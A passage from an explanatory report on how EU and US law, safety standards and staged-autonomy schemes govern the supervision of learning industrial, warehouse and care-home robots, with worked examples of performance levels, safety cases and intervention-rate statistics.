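The European Union also limits what learning may change. A self-evolving machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For example, a cart may learn to approach a shelf better, but not to shrink the protective field around its scanner. These limits suit a design that freezes the safety functions while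 the rest of the robot keeps learning.

The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep them for a year. It must also keep, for five years, a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale. Both records are only for showing authorities that the machine meets the requirements. Mahler expects disputes over access when someone wants the data for another purpose, such as a compensation claim.

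These rules depend heavily on what a maker can foresee and define. In the fleet experiments, training that helped some robots made others worse, and nobody could have known without testing which tasks would suffer. Mahler adds that users often choose a robot's tasks and working area, and may change them frequently or fit a new arm or hand, so the limits need to be adjustable. Mahler leaves the details to future standards.

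A site that changes a robot can become legally responsible for it as if it were the manufacturer. This happens when the change is a "substantial modification", which must meet three conditions:

1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

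Nightly retraining that the manufacturer planned would not meet the first condition, so it would not be a substantial modification. The manufacturer should have covered it in the original risk assessment. If a warehouse retrains a cart in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and the cart then needs an extra scanner connected to its safety system, the warehouse probably takes on the manufacturer's duties. The warehouse does not take on those duties if the retraining makes the cart drop more parcels but endangers no one.

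### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The rule requiring outside assessment depends on the term "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation doesn't define. The term clearly covers a safety function that keeps learning while the robot is in use. The dispute is over whether it also covers a network that the maker trained and then froze, such as a camera system that recognises people and stops the robot.

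Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that such a network counts. It reads the rule as covering any system capable of learned behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place. A frozen network can still respond unpredictably to patterns it never saw in training. Intertek sells machinery compliance and AI assurance services, so it would benefit commercially from this reading, and it cites no court or regulator that has adopted it.

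The recitals give Intertek's position some support. In them, the European Union justifies outside assessment by citing four characteristics of self-evolving systems: dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. Freezing a network does not reduce its dependence on data or its opacity.

But the rule's wording suggests that a frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving. The rule covers self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the term "self-evolving" would add almost nothing if it applied to all machine learning. The duty to assess the machine's intended evolution also concerns changes over its life, and a frozen network doesn't change by itself.

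Another recital makes the matter less clear. It exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network arguably meets the first condition, because it can no longer learn, but it fits the second poorly, because nobody programmed its rules for recognising a person. It therefore falls between the systems the recital includes and those it exempts.

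On balance, the narrower reading is closer to the law's wording, though Intertek's better fits the reasons behind it. The choice matters less for a detector sold separately, because devices that detect people already need outside assessment unless they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A maker would struggle to find such standards for a learned detector, since TR 5469, the international report on AI in safety functions, contains only guidance. A frozen detector sold separately would therefore probably need assessment by a notified body under either reading.

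The dispute matters most when a robot maker builds its own learned detector into the robot. The rule on self-evolving systems expressly covers built-in ones, but the rule on person-detection devices appears to cover only those sold separately. On the narrower reading of "self-evolving", the maker could therefore assess its own frozen detector. An outside check would be worthwhile whichever reading is right, because it is hard to prove how often such a detector misses people.

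The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that could help clarify what "self-evolving" means. National authorities, industry, trade unions, consumer representatives, notified bodies and standards organisations are drafting it, according to the Machinery Experts Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025). The subgroup on AI safety functions had 41 members in November 2025 and planned to have three draft texts by January 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *News on the future guide for the Machinery Regulation*, the editorial group had not fully approved the AI drafts in October 2026, and the chapter on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. The Commission has released four chapters, on cybersecurity, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. The finished guide will not be legally binding, so a court may still have to decide what the term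 means.

Until then, a maker whose robot has a built-in learned safety function would be wise to plan for outside assessment. The maker can avoid the question by using the learned detector only to supplement a certified scanner.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act originally added a second set of rules for some of the same machines. If a machine needed outside assessment because of a learned safety component, that component also counted as a high-risk AI system. A maker of a learned emergency stop therefore had to comply with both laws.

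Industry argues that this double regulation would make manufacturers meet overlapping requirements without a matching gain in safety. Mahler, writing before the change, found that both laws required human oversight and record-keeping but differed in the details. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires event logs to be kept for at least six months. Such differences especially burden small companies, and about 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized.

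The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, removed the overlap by moving machinery to a part of the Act where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Makers now only have to follow the approach in the Machinery Regulation, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it took effect three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

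The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU has machinery standards for high-risk AI, makers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

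The Machinery Regulation will therefore apply for more than 18 months before the AI safeguards have to apply. The Omnibus caused only part of that gap, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for products were not due until August 2027 anyway. The Omnibus postponed those rules by a year for other products as well.

Trade unions objected to taking machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules, and they have some reason to worry. Article 26 of the Act requires those who use a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. It also requires employers to tell affected workers before using such a system in the workplace. The Commission does not have to carry these duties over into the machinery rules, and it would find that hard to do anyway, because the part of the Machinery Regulation it can amend covers how makers design and build machines, not how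 employers use them.

Workers still have some protection under general EU workplace law, which requires employers to assess risks and to inform and consult their staff. Member states can also set further rules on the use of machinery. The industry was right that having two sets of design rules was wasteful, but the EU could have merged them and kept the AI Act's specific duties for employers.

The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only improve performance, efficiency or convenience don't qualify. That exclusion makes sense for a policy that chooses grasps, but a site may use a system for something other than its provider's stated purpose. For example, a grower might rely on a camera system to protect people even though its maker sold it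 only to make driving smoother.

A change in European Union law could also make it easier to collect evidence. Member states may now allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery before it goes on sale, if they first adopt a framework of safeguards and notify the Commission. A country could use this rule to run a better version of California's tractor trial.

### The employer's duty in the United States

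The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation, so a maker doesn't need a certificate or a declaration of safety before selling an industrial robot. The main legal duty falls on the employer. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on this general duty and on broader rules, such as those on machine guarding.

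To show that an employer broke the general duty, OSHA has to establish four things:

- The workplace contained a hazard.
- The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
- The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
- The employer had a feasible way to remove or substantially reduce it.

The duty does not require anyone to be present or on call. An employer may leave a robot unsupervised if it can protect people without a supervisor, but may need to provide one if having someone watch the robot is the only feasible way to control a serious hazard. This gives employers flexibility, but they may not find out whether they judged correctly until after an accident or inspection.

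In 2025 the maximum fine for one serious violation was $16,550, about the cost of four weeks of round-the-clock supervision at $25 an hour. Lost production and compensation claims probably give employers a stronger reason to prevent accidents than fines do.

Voluntary standards help specify what the general duty requires. R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, covers industrial robot arms. R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots. Its Part 1 is for makers, Part 2 is for the integrators who turn the robots into a working system, and Part 3, released in autumn 2026, is for the companies that use them.

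Part 3 covers risk assessment, change management, training and inspection. All four matter for a robot with learned behavior, but change management matters most if the robot keeps learning. If a warehouse counts a new policy version as a change, as it would new shelving or routes, it has a reason to check the update before the whole fleet runs it. Otherwise, an overnight update could alter how every cart behaves without anyone at the site reviewing it.

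An employer doesn't break the law merely by ignoring these standards. But OSHA can use a standard as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and has a feasible way to control it. Part 3 of R15.08 makes it easier to find such evidence when the mistake is in how a site runs its robots, such as poor training. It will be less useful on farms and in public car parks, because R15.08 is meant for industrial sites.

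### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Must a person be present, on call or named? | Does it cover learning after sale? | Who must prove safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, mobile robots | On call in effect, where the supervisory function is required | Yes, as far as the maker can foresee it | The maker, plus a notified body for self-evolving safety functions |
| Machinery Regulation, fixed arms | No general requirement | Yes, on the same terms | The maker, plus a notified body for self-evolving safety functions |
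| EU AI safeguards due by August 2028 | Undecided, but they must reflect the AI Act's rule on human oversight | Yes, for high-risk AI, including monitoring after sale | Mainly the maker |
| US general duty | Only if a serious hazard makes it necessary | Only if it creates a recognised hazard | Nobody in advance, and OSHA must prove a violation |
| R15.06 and R15.08 (voluntary) | Depends on the risk assessment | Partly, through change management in R15.08 Part 3 | Makers, integrators and users, each for their own part |

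None of these rules requires someone to stand beside every robot, but California's operator rule for farm machinery requires a person at or near the controls.

The difference in who must prove safety matters after an accident. Suppose an overnight update makes warehouse carts take corners faster, and one hits a worker. In the EU, authorities can ask the maker whether it foresaw such an update, how it assessed the risk, and what the safety system recorded. The maker should already have the answers in its files. In the United States, OSHA would investigate the employer and have to show that the danger was recognised. That could be difficult if the update came from the maker and nobody at the warehouse knew it changed the carts' speed.

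The general duty protects only employees, so if the same thing happened to a visitor in an American car park, the visitor would have to sue the robot's maker or operator. The visitor would probably need the company's records to show what the update had changed.

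## How is the amount of supervision decided for a given robot and site?

Neither the European nor the American rules specify how many people must supervise a robot, so whoever runs the site has to decide. Engineers usually start by listing the hazards, rating each one, and working out how reliable the safety function against it has to be. They then write down the operating conditions under which those ratings hold, and choose a form of supervision last, for the risk that remains. If they started by deciding to have someone on call, they could easily count that person as protection against a collision that would be over before anyone could react.

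### From a hazard to a performance level

ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels a to e, includes a chart for choosing the required level. To use it, an engineer judges whether an injury would be slight or serious (fatal or lasting), how much people are exposed to the hazard, and whether someone in danger could realistically get out of the way.

| Injury | Exposure | Level if avoidance is possible | Level if it is scarcely possible |
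|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

The chart is coarse. A lost finger and a death both count as serious. Two competent engineers may also disagree about whether a person could avoid the hazard, and their answer can change the tolerated rate of dangerous failures tenfold. If a standard for the type of machine already sets a level, as ISO 10218 does for robot arms, engineers use that instead.

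### One cart in two aisles

For example, a cart that weighs 300 kilograms when loaded and drives at 1.5 metres a second could drop its load, stop in front of a fire exit or, at worst, pin somebody against a rack.

In an aisle that the cart shares with pickers, an injury would be serious and people are exposed all day. If the aisle is wide enough for them to step aside, the chart gives level d. At a blind corner they couldn't step aside in time, so the chart gives level e, which most safety-rated laser scanners don't reach. The engineers would normally change how the cart drives instead. If it takes the corner at 0.3 metres a second, people can avoid it and level d is enough.

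The other aisle has a fence and a gate. Nobody works there, but a technician goes in about once a day, so exposure is low. But someone crouching behind a rack to pick up a fallen box could hardly avoid a cart, so the chart gives level d again. This time the level applies to the gate switch that stops all the carts. The aisle is "without people" only while that switch works and nobody climbs the fence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) lists trespassers among the uncontrolled factors that human-operated machines often handle better than autonomous ones.

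The carts' reliability also affects the rating, because every hands-on intervention exposes somebody to danger. ISO 13849-1 suggests the higher exposure rating when people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes. If 20 carts each need hands-on help once an hour, somebody enters every three minutes, and the gate switch would need level e. The aisle would also be impractical, because if each visit stops all the carts for two minutes, they stand still for 40 minutes of every hour. Keeping visits to one every 15 minutes would require each cart to run for five hours between interventions.

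| | Shared aisle | Aisle without people |
|---|---|---|
| Main hazard | Cart pins a picker against a rack | Cart hits a technician who has gone in |
| Rating | Serious, frequent, avoidable | Serious, seldom, scarcely avoidable |
| Required level | d | d |
| Safety function | Scanner on each cart | Gate switch that stops all carts |
| Remaining risk | Leaning loads, blocked exits | Mistakes when entering and restarting |
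| Supervision | Trained staff on the floor, with remote help for decisions | Remote supervisor on call, technician for rescues |

Removing people from the aisle therefore hardly changes the performance level, but it changes the supervision. In the shared aisle, a leaning load may take minutes to fall, giving somebody nearby time to stop the cart. In the empty aisle, the load will land on the floor, and the supervisor's most important job is to make sure the technician has left before the carts restart.

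### Writing down the operating conditions

These ratings hold only for the aisles the engineers considered. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, shows how a vague description can hide a hazard. A list that includes just "walls" and "doors" doesn't identify the translucent ones, which a laser scanner may not detect. For a robot that works around the public, the list needs separate entries for "children" and "adults". For the cart, it would cover at least floor condition, lighting, aisle width, maximum load and who may be present.

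The robot also has to detect when it is leaving those conditions, using noisy, slow sensors. SACE recommends a margin, and a delay to stop the robot from switching back and forth at the boundary. A cart tested down to 100 lux might stop at 120 lux and resume only at 150 lux.

Handing control to a person at that point often works poorly because someone who hasn't been following the work needs time to catch up. Hawkins and colleagues add that people lose skills they seldom use, and may override a robot that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing. It is better for the cart to stop first and then call someone.

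### Safety cases for learned systems

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the bottom. SACE splits the main claim into safety inside the operating conditions and safety outside them. For the cart, part of the tree might look like this:

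- The cart is safe enough in aisle 4 throughout its working life.
  - Inside its operating conditions, it controls every hazard on the list.
    - It stops before reaching a person who comes round the corner. *Evidence: the scanner's certificate and 200 measured stops with a full load on this floor.*
  - Outside them, it notices and comes to a safe stop. *Evidence: trials with dimmed lights and a wet floor.*

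SACE covers the whole machine. Its companion, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), covers the learned parts in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Much of the work is turning a plain requirement into one that a network can be tested against. For example, "Identify pedestrians near the crossing" becomes a rule that the box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking, the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

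AMLAS accepts test results and mathematical proofs as evidence that the network meets its requirements. Someone independent of the developers has to do the verification, using data not used in training. A proof may cover very little, even though it sounds stronger than a test result. For example, a proof that tiny changes to the pixels of one image won't alter the network's answer provides almost no evidence about how the network performs in rain.

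The safety case must also explain how the machine handles the network's errors. In an example from AMLAS, a pedestrian detector needs only 80% accuracy because the car uses the majority result from several frames. If errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But a detector that misses a person behind a pallet in one frame is likely to miss them in the next, so the real gain is smaller.

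AMLAS suits a frozen person-detector much better than a general robot policy because it concentrates on networks trained in advance on labelled examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on traditional networks, not generative ones such as large language models, yet many robot policies are now derived from generative models. This matters less if a scanner and brakes protect people whatever the policy does, because the safety case then needs to prove much less about the policy. AMLAS allows for this.

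UL 4600, an American standard, lists the topics a safety case must cover and leaves the solutions to the developer. Its publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, gives examples such as what happens if mud covers a sensor, and says a safety case for a fleet will answer thousands of such questions. The delivery company Gatik bases the safety case for its driverless trucks on UL 4600. The standard also covers other products that work without human supervision, but its first edition, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), took its detailed prompts from road vehicles, so the makers of a vineyard robot would have to add their own, for instance about foliage and slopes.

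### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. Having an independent adviser on the project didn't prevent this.

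The criticism applies to the York methods too. SACE begins with the claim that the system is "sufficiently safe" and assumes that phrase has already been defined. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it. In a warehouse, pickers bear that risk. The methods do require a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. A failed test can send developers back to any earlier stage, but they can also respond by rewording the claim.

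UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can work for the developer, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. The developer also doesn't have to show the safety case to the public. The standard's scope, reproduced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

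A safety case is more useful if its writers state beforehand what evidence would disprove it. UL 4600 provides for this with safety performance indicators, which UL says the 2023 edition defines more precisely. Roughly, an indicator ties a claim to a measurement and a limit. For example, one night's scanner log can disprove the claim that the cart always stops before reaching anyone. A site could also pay someone to write an argument that the robot is unsafe, and compare it with the safety case.

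### Staged release and demotion

Even with a good safety case, nobody knows how a robot will behave at a new site until it has worked there, so it makes sense to start with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Somebody might walk beside the cart in the shared aisle with a stop button for the first weeks, then watch several carts from the end of the aisle, then go back to other work nearby and come when called. In the fenced aisle, the last stage could be remote supervision.

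Promotion should need evidence and a named person's approval, while demotion should be automatic, since a manager with orders to ship will find reasons to wait. Levels of Earned Autonomy, the draft scheme from Wybe Labs, works roughly like this. In its example, a robot that carries meals in a care home starts at A2, under supervision, and can earn A3. Eide and Holt sort incidents into three classes:

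- A departure from procedure without injury goes into the log.
- A minor injury or a near miss suspends the robot's permission automatically.
- An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

The scheme also requires the robot, when something goes wrong, to secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If the robot recovers by luck without following these steps, that counts against it.

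The draft doesn't solve a practical problem with automatic demotion. A robot demoted at two in the morning needs someone to watch it, and a site that has moved to on-call supervision probably no longer has anyone there to do that. The robot will have to stop until the day shift, so the site needs another way to get the robot's work done. Frozen policies make this worse, because carts that share a policy may all fall below the threshold on the same night.

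Loosening supervision also weakens the evidence for tightening it again. An on-call supervisor doesn't hear about problems the cart fails to detect, so the intervention rate can fall after the change even if the cart drives exactly as before.

### Are 400 hours enough?

For the care-home robot to earn A3, Eide and Holt propose four conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
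- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only those the robot's behaviour caused
- correct fallback behaviour in at least 98% of cases
- no unresolved incident involving a near miss, an injury or worse

They describe these values as proposals that nobody has validated empirically. They hope a Nordic research programme on care robots, which runs until 2029, will supply data to adjust them.

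At 0.25 per 100 hours, a robot may need one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions happen independently and at a constant rate, and λ is the number expected in 400 hours, the chance of seeing at most one is

(1 + λ) × e^(−λ).

| Robot's true intervention rate | Expected in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Half the limit | 0.5 | 91% |
| Exactly at the limit | 1 | 74% |
| Twice the limit | 2 | 41% |
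| Four times the limit | 4 | 9% |

So the test catches robots that are far over the limit but lets through many that exceed it by less. If a robot that fails can start another 400 hours, one with an intervention rate twice the limit has a 79% chance of passing within three attempts. Passing with one intervention shows, at 95% confidence, only that the robot's true rate is below about 1.2 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit.

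Showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit takes about 1,200 hours without an intervention, or about 1,900 hours with one. At six hours of meal rounds a day, 1,200 hours takes 200 days, which is a long time to pay a supervisor. A 400-hour trial may be a reasonable compromise if the site treats the result as a screening test.

The same count makes a poor trigger for demotion. If a site suspends a robot whenever it needs more than one intervention in a 400-hour period, a good robot that works round the clock and averages one intervention every 800 hours would be suspended by chance about twice a year. To reduce false demotions, the site has to tolerate more interventions before it acts, which makes it slower to catch a robot that has really got worse.

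The 98% threshold has a different problem. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the threshold, a robot must fall back correctly in 149 exceptions in a row, but it may cause only one intervention in the whole period. Nearly all the exceptions would have to come from other causes, such as a blocked corridor, or be staged by staff. Staging them seems better, since it takes days instead of months.

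All these figures are also based on the assumption that failures don't cluster, though they may after a distribution shift. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures require even more testing than the same number of failures spread out.

### Rare injuries

A robot could meet all four conditions and still be far too dangerous. If the care-home robot injures nobody in 400 hours, that rules out, at 95% confidence, only a rate worse than one injury every 133 hours, which is about one every three weeks at six hours a day.

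Longer trials are of limited help because showing that serious injuries are rare takes so many hours. Showing a rate below one serious injury per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a serious injury, or more than three years with ten robots running day and night. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, studied the same difficulty in self-driving cars, where the required rates are so low that testing alone may never be enough.

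Their answer is to combine the test with what engineers already had reason to believe, making the most pessimistic assumptions that those beliefs allow. Suppose that before the trial the engineers have confidence θ that the injury rate is no higher than a strict target ε, and that the site needs it to be below a looser limit p. After T hours without an injury, a version of the formula for hours instead of miles gives

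confidence = θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)].

Take p as one injury in 100,000 hours and ε as one in a million. If the engineers start out 90% confident, they reach 95% after about 83,000 hours, which ten robots could complete in just under a year. If they start at 50%, they need about 327,000 hours, and the prior belief has saved nothing. (Confidence here means the probability that the claim is true, which isn't quite what it means in the 300,000-hour calculation.)

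The result then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Engineers can estimate that share for a scanner, a relay and a brake, which have a long history, but mostly can't for a learned policy. The test hours are therefore much stronger evidence of safety for a robot with a simple safety layer.

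### How much evidence survives an update?

On a strict view, none of the intervention record carries over to an updated version, because the new version is a different policy. A robot that works 40 hours a week and is updated monthly would then never reach 400 hours, since it spends only about 170 on each version. AMLAS is nearly as strict, and requires developers to repeat the whole deployment stage, including integration tests, for every update.

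The evidence about injuries may stay valid longer. Zhao and colleagues argue that if a simple safety layer prevents most accidents, the accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. They call this a first approximation, because an update also changes which mistakes the safety layer has to catch. If a new version of the cart's policy takes heavier loads round the corner, the old stopping tests no longer apply, even though the scanner is unchanged.

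*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a cautious method for using an old system's failure history to assess a replacement that its makers believe is better. That belief needs its own evidence, since new training made some robots worse in the fleet experiments. A sensible rule would keep the evidence for the parts the update can't affect and move the robot back one stage of supervision until the new version has a record.

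### What to count

The intervention rate depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators. If a meal robot hesitates ten times in 400 hours, a nervous supervisor might help it five times and a relaxed one once, and only the relaxed supervisor's robot would qualify for less supervision. A supervisor who wants the robot to pass can also choose not to intervene. Someone must also decide which interventions the robot's behaviour caused, and that person may work for the company that wants supervision reduced.

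*The Digital Apprentice*, which concerns software agents, warns that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. It recommends occasionally planting errors to find out which. In the care home, somebody could put the wrong meal on the robot's tray. If the supervisor catches six of ten planted errors, three recorded interventions suggest that about five were needed.

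Even an accurately reported intervention rate is a poor guide to danger. Zhao and colleagues accept trends in disengagements, the self-driving car equivalent of interventions, as a planning tool but reject them as a basis for safety decisions. The rate is still useful to a warehouse because it determines how many people to hire.

Near misses are a better measure of danger. The cart's own scanner can record every time a person comes closer than the required separation distance while the cart is moving, whether or not anybody intervenes. If there were 100 near misses for every serious injury, the 300,000 hours would fall to 3,000. But that ratio is a guess for any new robot, and an update can change it. A site has to count near misses per encounter with a person, because otherwise it could improve its score by sending everyone away, as happened in the Monarch tractor trial.

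Under the Wybe Labs draft, a near miss suspends the robot at once. This is cautious, but if the site depends on staff to report near misses, they may soon stop reporting them because each report suspends the robot. Automatic logging avoids this, as would a rule that suspends the robot only after several minor near misses.

Another option is to weight events by severity, with perhaps 1 point for a stuck robot, 10 for a near miss and 1,000 for an injury. Suppose one cart gets stuck four times and another gets stuck once but has three near misses. The first looks four times worse if only interventions are counted, but it scores 4 points and the second scores 31. This ranking is more sensible, though it depends on weights that somebody made up, and a single injury would outweigh everything else in the total. Publishing the separate counts beside the score would let a worker who shares the aisle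 with the cart apply different weights.
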